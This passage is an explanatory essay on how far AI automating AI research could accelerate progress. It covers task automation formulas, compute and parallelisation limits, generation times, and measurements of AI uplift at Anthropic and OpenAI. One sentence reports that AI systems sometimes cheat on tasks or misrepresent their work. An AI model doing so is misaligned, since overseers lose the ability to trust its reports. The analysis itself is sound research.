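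The disagreement is therefore about how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks, and whether it keeps shrinking. In Jones and Tonetti's slow future, that share initially falls by 1.7 per cent a year, and in their fast future by 4 per cent. By their approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if the share falls faster than about 1.75 per cent a year and heads towards zero. The slow future is just below this threshold. Its growth would climb towards 19 per cent a year, but so gradually that the change would be hard to see for decades.

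The formula (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) illustrates what this would mean in AI research. Suppose a company's research staff stays the same size, AI does unlimited amounts of any task it can do, and people always move to the tasks that remain. The table shows research output if AI starts out doing none of the tasks and each year takes on half of those that remain.

| Year | Tasks left to people | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 |
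|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 25% | 16 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 64 | 20 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 256 | 53 |

Output can still grow about three- or fourfold every year when the elasticity is below 1. But if AI could never take over the last fifth of the tasks, output would level off at 25 or 10 times its original level, and further growth would have to come from hiring more people or from people getting better at their work.

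The table also shows how demanding the condition is. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, so at an elasticity of 0.3, halving the human share every year would expand research labour only slightly faster than ordinary hiring did. For progress to keep speeding up, the human share would have to halve at ever shorter intervals. This could happen if each generation of AI were much better than the last at learning new tasks, but not if the easiest tasks were automated first and each remaining task were harder than the one before.

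### Tasks that may stay with people

Chan and colleagues say there is no good evidence on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit progress. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts about this at a closed workshop in July 2025. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently.

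Some expected AI to do a growing share of research and speed it up by a factor of 10, then 100, then 1,000. Others thought that automation might advance just as far but run into diminishing returns, or that a few tasks would limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. Another possibility, which the report calls the expanding pie, is that progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. The formulas above leave this out because they assume a fixed list of tasks. If supervising thousands of agents becomes a new skilled job, people's share of the work could hold steady even as AI takes over more of the old tasks.

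The workshop report ranks research tasks in four levels. Engineering is at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. Toner and colleagues knew of no standard tests for the top two levels when they wrote the report. They warn that clear evidence about those levels may not appear until shortly before full automation.

Research taste, the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, belongs near the top of the ladder. It is a likely bottleneck because experiments take a lot of computing power, and a workforce with poor taste could waste a company's chips on ideas that a good researcher would have rejected. The best evidence that taste will not remain exclusive to people is that AI can sometimes predict which research ideas will work. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic that AI is sometimes better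 than experts at judging which next step is worth taking.

Those are judgements about existing options, and the outcome soon shows who was right. Choosing a research programme is harder to learn because the options are vague and success may take years to become clear. Even so, a company that could use AI to discard most of its bad ideas would get more from the people who make the larger decisions.

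Long projects may also still need people. In 2023, AI systems could complete only research tasks that took a person seconds, and the best now complete some that take experts hours or days. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI would complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. But the trend may not extend to managing real projects. Toner and colleagues point out that most tests use tasks with clear instructions and a definite measure of success. Real projects often have vague goals, require a lot of background knowledge and involve other people. They also require researchers to keep learning as they work, whereas the AI systems of early 2026 could learn only from the information supplied for a given task.

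People also judge results that no program can score, such as whether a surprising measurement is a discovery or a bug. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from the company's own research, though experienced staff can solve them in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so somebody has to check what they report. But companies already use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, which used to require human judgement.

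AI does not have to match people at all of these tasks before research speeds up. In a 2026 essay, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, suggested a useful milestone: the point at which a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. AI might still be worse at planning at that point, but it could make up for this with constant checking, a great deal of computation and large numbers of AI systems.

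People would still be valuable if some research tasks needed them, because they could leave the other work to AI and concentrate on what they do best. Forethought guesses that people and AI together might supply ten times as much research labour as either could alone, which would make software progress about three times as fast if labour and compute mattered equally. On these rough figures, progress could speed up sharply while a company still depended on its staff for important decisions.

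### Does AI need people to supply its data?

People also contribute to AI research by producing examples for models to learn from. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for use in AI training. Other firms hire experts to design practice problems or turn existing software into exercises. Ordinary text is also running short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of AI progress after 2028.

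Experts can demonstrate only what they know how to do. Once AI surpasses them, further progress needs better examples than any person can provide. AI can produce some of these itself by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check, or by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and learning from the result. An employee of a leading AI company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to create about a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have built alone.

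New methods would also have little training data. AI systems can work with the Transformer partly because people have written millions of articles, answers and programs that explain or use it. If AI invents a replacement, it will not have this body of material. A few AI-written papers would not be enough, because today's models need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. AI might therefore be worse at research with methods it invented than with methods people developed.

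Forethought accepts both problems but argues that they would slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence (ability far beyond people's). If poor data made each step 50 per cent longer, the steps would take six months and six weeks, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion.

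This is a good reply to the claim that running out of human data would stop progress, but it assumes that the handicap stays about the same at every step. In the earlier example with r at 1.39, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency took 76 per cent as long as the one before. Progress would still accelerate if the shortage of data made each doubling 10 per cent harder than the last, but not if it made each one a third harder. Forethought gives reasons to expect a one-off slowdown instead of a growing one, but there are no measurements of data quality above the human level to test this.

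A reader of the essay argued that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so AI would have to relearn it from the few examples available whenever the methods changed. Acceleration without more chips might therefore be impossible until AI could learn from as few examples as people do. Forethought expects AI to reach that point during the explosion itself, but if the reader is right, AI might have to reach it before such an acceleration could begin.

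It also concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but far less material that demonstrates good taste. If skills learned on one task continue to transfer poorly to others, companies may have to record their researchers at work or build exercises for almost every part of the job. In that case, the people who do the research would largely determine when an explosion could begin, even if they had little effect on its speed afterwards.

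### Narrow and broad improvement

The tasks AI has taken over so far may be unlike the ones that remain. Toner and colleagues describe the view that the automated tasks are unusually easy to specify and check. If so, fast progress on them would bring AI to the next obstacle sooner but wouldn't help overcome it. An AI system might become far better than people at writing code and speeding up training runs, yet hardly improve at choosing research directions. Its gains would have little effect in the formulas above, because they would add to a kind of labour that was already plentiful.

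Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about whether AI able to automate AI research would also succeed at most other work. Some thought it obvious that it would, while others expected AI to need costly new data for each field. Even the best experts in fields such as medicine and materials science learn by trial and error, with each experiment guiding the next. Automated laboratories and simulations could shorten this process, but nobody knows in how many fields they will work.

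Forethought answers by distinguishing a trained model from the method used to train it. A model trained to play chess cannot play Go, a very different board game, but Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games with the same training method. The Transformer was developed to process text and is now also used for images, sound and robots. An AI system that was good only at AI research might therefore invent a better training method, which companies could then apply to everything else.

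The examples show that learning methods can carry over to very different tasks. They are weaker evidence about how quickly AI would learn messy jobs, since AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, each with a clear result. For other jobs, AI would need records of people at work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens, they would produce about 300 years of experience for AI to learn from in four months. It guesses that in competitive industries AI could learn most jobs within a year of an intelligence explosion. Firms would first have to share those records, and AI companies now attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

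## What limits a very large research workforce?

If AI systems can do every task in AI research as well as an expert, no task has to wait for a person, and a company can have as many researchers as its chips can run. But it might not be able to make good use of them all.

### How many AI researchers could one company run?

Chan and colleagues divide the amount of text a company's models can produce in a day by the amount a model produces while doing a researcher's daily work. They measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. By their estimate, the chips that OpenAI uses to run its models can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a test made up of AI research problems, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives:

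10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

The estimate is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of roughly 2 million to 200 million.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in 2025 that the company could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval of 400,000 to 300 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how many tokens make up a day's work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, and on that basis OpenAI could run 80 million workers. Based on the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks, it could run between 2.4 million and 24 million.

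These are estimates for a company that uses all those chips for research and none to serve customers, with expert AI that takes no more computing power to run than today's models. If the company used only a tenth of the chips for research, and each day of expert work took ten times as many tokens, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000, which is still far more researchers than any AI company employs.

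### Organising the work

In the innovation equation, the effect of having a thousand times as many researchers depends on λ. If λ is 0.5, progress becomes about 32 times as fast, and if λ is 0.25, less than six times as fast. With the λ of 1.40 from the 17-month example, progress would become almost 16,000 times as fast, which is a good reason not to extend that estimate to a workforce of this size.

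Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which drew on his experience of managing a huge software project at IBM, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from colleagues who would otherwise be working, and somebody has to divide the tasks again. Larger teams also have more to communicate. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form almost 500,000. Organisations avoid most of these conversations by dividing people into groups with separate tasks, but then the groups may duplicate one another's work or produce parts that don't fit together.

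Brooks's law applies to projects that are already late, and a company with years to prepare can absorb new staff more easily. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They found that large teams tended to develop existing ideas, while small teams more often took a field in a new direction. A company might therefore do better with four million teams of five agents than with one team of 20 million, although it would then need a way to compare four million sets of results.

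AI may also change the best size for a human team. In Fourie's model in *AI and the Research Team*, AI makes research cheaper, so laboratories do more of it, but AI also takes over some of each team member's work. Team size therefore grows at first and may later shrink. In fields where AI could eventually do all the work, teams are typically largest when it can already do nearly all of it. If so, a company's human staff could keep getting harder to coordinate until shortly before full automation.

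### Parallelisation technology

In the standard equation, a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, and probably repeat the process several times.

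More researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people or AI systems do them at the same time, and combine the results. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. In production, by contrast, a company that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods, because a second factory can do exactly what the first one does.

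At any moment, then, there is a limit to how many researchers a field can use. Trammell calls the tools and methods that raise this limit parallelisation technology. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents lets a project use more of them. The standard equation becomes:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β), where E = min(L, P)

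Here L is the research labour available, and P is the most labour that existing parallelisation technology can use. When P is smaller than L, adding researchers makes no difference until P rises.

The speed at which P rises then matters as much as r. As a simple illustration, suppose that P grows in proportion to A^q and is the limiting factor from the start. Under full automation, progress accelerates only if q is above 1/r. With the λ and β of the 17-month example, the results are:

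| Growth of the limit | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| q = 1 (as fast as the workforce) | Ten times as fast after about 17 months |
| q = 0.8 | Ten times as fast after about 55 months |
| q = 0.72 | Stays the same |
| q = 0.6 | Slows down |

Past data contain little information about q. Trammell thinks the limit has usually risen fast enough for the number of researchers to matter more, so the limit would have had little effect on the historical record. It could start to matter when the workforce grows a thousandfold.

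A company cannot divide up AI research by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result, because there are far too many possibilities. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. Researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better when they know the results of earlier experiments.

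Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. A short test on one problem would be a better guide to today's limit than to how quickly the limit rises. Measuring the rise would require repeating the test with newer tools and agents.

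### Faster, smarter and easier to copy

AI researchers could think faster than people as well as outnumber them. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and a company can run either 20 million AI researchers at human speed or 2 million at ten times that speed. The total amount of thinking is the same, but the smaller group makes progress about three times as fast, provided that nobody has to wait for experiments. In practice, running a model faster usually takes more computing power per token, so the gain would be smaller.

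A company could also replace its weaker agents with copies of the best one, and every copy could read the same code and experiment records. Trammell accepts that switching from human to AI researchers could therefore greatly increase, one time, the number who can work together. He also notes that AI systems would presumably not leave to start a competing company.

Copies of an AI system are likely to share blind spots. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. Today's AI systems are much less varied than a human team of the same size. Trammell expects that developers could eventually make them more varied than people, but this would take deliberate investment.

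Greater intelligence is the best reason to think that organisation will not impose a fixed limit. A better researcher can see which experiment is unnecessary or find a simpler way to divide a problem, which helps even when adding workers does not. Many models leave out this effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, treats efficiency gains like growth in the number of AI researchers, and capability gains as letting AI do more of the tasks. Research capacity in that model can never exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, so one brilliant AI researcher cannot do the work of a thousand ordinary ones. A model that counts only workers may therefore overestimate what large numbers of researchers can do and underestimate what better ones can do.

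### Enough chips for the experiments

Even very clever researchers need computing power to test some of their ideas. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, and used about 44 per cent of it to run models. The rest would give 3,000 human researchers about 200 chips each for training and experiments, while seven million AI researchers would have about one chip for every eleven of them.

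It is unclear how much limited compute would hold back a very large research workforce. A good researcher can replace some experiments with careful thought, by designing a better test or ruling out an idea in advance. But if every idea needs a large test before anybody can trust it, more thinking soon stops helping. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour measures how easily one can replace the other.

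Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each possibility would mean for AI that can replace human researchers on a fixed stock of chips. In the terms of the innovation equation:

| Elasticity between compute and labour | Progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is larger than β, so r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ times labour's weight in research is larger than β |
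| Below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

The condition in the last row would let a human team of fixed size produce an explosion by itself, and Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible. An elasticity below 1 would therefore probably rule out a software intelligence explosion that keeps accelerating.

They estimated the elasticity from the choices of four companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. They compared research compute per employee with the cost of an employee relative to the cost of compute. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute gets relatively cheaper, compute and employees can probably replace each other.

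Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. Whitfill and Wu's simplest calculation gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute.

Their other calculation allows for the growing size of frontier models. A test that was large enough for a model in 2018 may reveal little about a model in 2024, so they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its latest model:

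number of near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x measures how much smaller than the full training run an experiment can be and still be good enough. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is good enough, x is 1,000. Training runs grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on compute, as they would if nothing could replace these experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

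The two results lead to very different forecasts. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight, and labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same. Research effort would then grow about 330-fold if the elasticity were 2.58, but would not grow at all if it were zero.

There are good reasons to doubt both calculations. Allowing for the size of training runs reversed the result of the simplest one, which should not have happened if that calculation were right. The calculation based on near-frontier experiments needs a record of how much compute each company used for research, which is not public. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments had never changed, and they warn that this estimate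 "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. They also used job advertisements and similar sources to fill gaps in the wage data.

Even perfect data would describe only human researchers, who may be worse than future AI at learning from small tests. The calculation treats x as fixed, but if AI researchers learned to get the same information from a test a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But a small test can miss the advantage of a method that works best at large scale, as the Transformer does, unless researchers know how that advantage grows with scale.

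Better algorithms may also let experiments use less compute, but Chan and colleagues note that this does not remove the bottleneck by itself if full training runs improve in the same proportion. A company that uses each gain to train a more capable model will need tests that use proportionally more effective compute. If it instead keeps its models at the same level for a while and trains them with less compute, it can run more full-size experiments on the same chips, but its AI researchers will not get smarter during that time.

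### How long each round takes

A company with unlimited researchers and chips would still have to wait for some things. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues stress that some computing problems are inherently serial, meaning each step needs the result of the one before. Extra chips do not shorten such a calculation, though faster chips do. Training a model is serial in this way because each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one.

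*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) examines how such waiting affects a feedback loop. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one trip round the loop takes, from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build. The standard equation has no generation time, because each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. That is how the 17-month example could reach infinity in about 19 months.

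In Ord's model, the AI system improves in steps. If every step takes at least a month, at most twelve steps fit into a year. Each step adds a finite amount, so ability at the end of the year is finite, however large the steps are. Ability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many steps fit into that time, so the time per step, or generation time, has to shrink towards zero.

For ability to become infinite by some date, the time each step takes also has to shrink quickly. If the steps take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite at any date. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all fit into two years, and ability goes to infinity by the end of that time even if each step adds the same amount.

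Suppose a new generation of models takes a year to develop, with nine months of research followed by a three-month main training run. Each generation halves the research time for the next. The table shows when each generation is ready if training time also halves, and if it stays at three months.

| Generation | Months until ready, if everything speeds up | Months until ready, if training takes three months |
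|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 32.4 |
| 10 | 24.0 | 48.0 |

In the last column, the company eventually produces four generations a year instead of one. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, capability doubles each year at first and later grows sixteenfold each year. That would be an intelligence explosion in the sense that years of progress would happen in months, although capability would never become infinite.

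Ord thinks it plausible that progress would begin at a human pace, speed up as AI shortened the generation time, settle at a much faster exponential pace, and finally level off as AI approached some limit on its ability. Growth rates would rise steadily in the second period. A forecaster who saw monthly growth go from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent might conclude that progress would soon become infinite, but the same figures also fit a process that never reaches infinity.

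The three months in the example need not be fixed. Chan and colleagues mention that companies can repeatedly improve a finished model with further training instead of starting again. More efficient training also lets a company reach the same level of ability sooner, but the company must then choose between finishing early and using the full three months to make a better model. Chan and colleagues do not know how much either method can help.

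Researchers can also use their waiting time better. *Agent level parallelism* suggests that an AI researcher could refine its theory and plan its next experiment while it waits for the results of the last one. A company could also pause that researcher and use its chips to run the experiment, or to run another researcher whose work was more urgent. These methods keep the chips in use, but they don't shorten an experiment whose result everybody needs.

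Ord points out that feedback loops run at very different speeds. Designing a successor to today's best chip-making machines could take decades, improving the main training run takes months, and improving the software that surrounds a model can take seconds. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same, because each covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research. If he is right, the pace of an explosion would depend mostly on the slower loops.

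### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) uses several of these limits to argue against a fast takeoff. Lambert accepts that AI systems are becoming central to the development of their successors, and expected 2026 to bring rapid progress. But an explosion also needs each round of improvement to produce a larger one, without losing efficiency. Lambert expects losses from complexity and organisation to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

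One limit is the kind of work that AI can automate. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and improving one ability can damage another. According to Lambert, over 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. Adding more agents to the same problem also produces more repetition. People still control billions of dollars' worth of chips and argue over which projects should get them, a source of friction that Lambert considers permanent but small.

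The evidence since Lambert published the essay in March 2026 is mixed. Between that month and August, the share of Anthropic's research that AI completed with little supervision rose steeply, which suggests that the range of work AI can automate was growing quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes a similar change in how many agents one person can use. By June, the top 1 per cent of OpenAI's internal users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, the equivalent of two and a half agents working around the clock. But that total can include repeated or useless work, so it does not show that the losses are small.

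A calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is more favourable to Lambert's view. They estimate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on a common scale of AI ability would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort. Progress over the last two years suggests that the actual gain is still below that. They stress that there is almost no direct evidence on the size of this gain, which could rise as AI takes over more of the work.

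Losing a constant share of research effort slows progress but does not stop it from accelerating, because each improvement still enlarges the useful workforce in the same proportion. If half of all AI research effort were always wasted, every stage in the 17-month example would take 2.6 times as long, and progress would become ten times as fast after about 45 months.

Lambert's conclusion follows only if the losses grow with the number of agents. With r at 1.39, acceleration stops if each doubling of the workforce adds less than about 65 per cent to useful work. This loss would have to come on top of the duplication that λ already includes. Lambert gives plausible reasons for the losses to grow, but no measurements of how fast. The prediction of a straight line is also hard to test, because intelligence has no natural unit.

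Experiments with today's AI agents may not show what limits a very large research workforce. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that agents which cannot yet do all of the research will run into diminishing returns, even if later systems that can do all of it would not. If a team of today's agents stops making progress, the cause may therefore be the team's size or one missing skill that the next model will have.

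## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Figures from inside AI companies differ widely, but they could all be correct because they measure different things. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code as in 2024, its staff guessed that AI made them about 12 times as fast, and its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Output per person is the amount a person produces, such as lines of code. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's research work as a whole, so a researcher with an uplift of 3 gets as much done in one day as in three days without AI. The pace of AI progress is how quickly the models improve. A researcher who writes eight times as much code with AI usually has an uplift much smaller than 8, because researchers also plan, read and discuss results. Progress usually speeds up by less than the uplift, because it also depends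 on compute.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is to decide at random when people may use AI. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR allowed AI for some and forbade it for others. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

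This result is now largely out of date as a measure of AI tools, but it still shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). With AI, the original developers took 18 per cent less time and the new ones 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9 per cent slowdown.

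METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made developers less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to record how long each task took.

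The developers' reluctance is some evidence that AI had become more useful, though they may also have found the work more pleasant with it. METR considers the trial very weak evidence about the size of the gain and is redesigning it.

### What happens to the extra code

Two studies from 2026 measured output instead of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

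Anthropic's figures on code, published in *When AI builds itself*, show a larger rise. Code per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much approved code to the company's software per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

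AI performance on single tasks can improve even faster. Tom's Hardware reported on a recurring Anthropic test in which each new model tries to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. As with AlphaEvolve's tasks, a computer can score this one, so the result is weak evidence of how much faster a whole research project goes.

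A better measure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's August figure of 26 per cent. By Amdahl's law, if this work would have taken 26 per cent of people's time and now takes none, research is 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real speedup should be higher, because AI also helps with much of the remaining 74 per cent.

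At OpenAI, too, agents do more of the research than in January 2026 and use much more of the research compute. This doesn't show how much sooner the company reaches a given result, because agents can use a lot of compute on work of little value.

People now also limit how much of their agents' work a company can use. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Employees therefore spend time building tools to keep track of agents, and this new work could easily be counted as a gain in output.

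### From eight times the code to uplift

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out the uplift from Anthropic's figure for code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, but the calculation makes clear what one has to believe. Its simplest version is:

uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code per person has increased, and β is the share of a researcher's time spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, uplift is √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI does not speed up the other half of the job, and that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1.

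The result barely changes with a different elasticity:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up of each hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as they get faster at it, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding enormously more productive. That would free up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller gain in coding productivity produces the same amount of code. The implied speed-up in research overall is therefore nearly the same in both cases.

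The calculation is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold. Adjusting for this, and for AI speeding up important code less than routine code, reduces the uplift to about 2. Some of the code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the links between a project's tasks, which nobody would have bothered to program by hand.

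But if AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's own central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5.

To get from uplift to the pace of research, Kwa used a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour slightly more weight than compute:

pace of research = (uplift)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

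With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. So when Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had made its overall progress well under twice as fast, its researchers could still have been individually more than twice as fast.

### Asking the staff

Companies and outside researchers have also asked people how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work. On average, they estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. An early look at respondents' output suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

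Estimates at Anthropic of the productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent (an uplift of 2), according to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. But in an interview that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a total speed-up of 15 to 20 per cent. If he meant the pace of research, Greenblatt's formula implies an uplift of about 1.3 to 1.4.

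The median answer rose to about 4x with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that, taken literally, this would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical employees who worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. It thought an uplift this large was very unlikely. Staff may have been describing how much AI sped up the tasks they now do with it, many of which they would otherwise have skipped.

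Anthropic used such a survey in its February risk report, where it argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this use of the survey and objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it.

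By October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, on average. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The upward trend in these estimates is more credible than their size, because a constant tendency to exaggerate would inflate early and late answers alike. The trend could still be misleading if people have come to expect more from AI.

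### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these measurements directly shows how fast models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

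METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

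The estimate of 1.9 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

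Including unreleased models strengthened the case for acceleration. METR dated each one from when most Anthropic employees could use it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but that the internal models do not fit this reading. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

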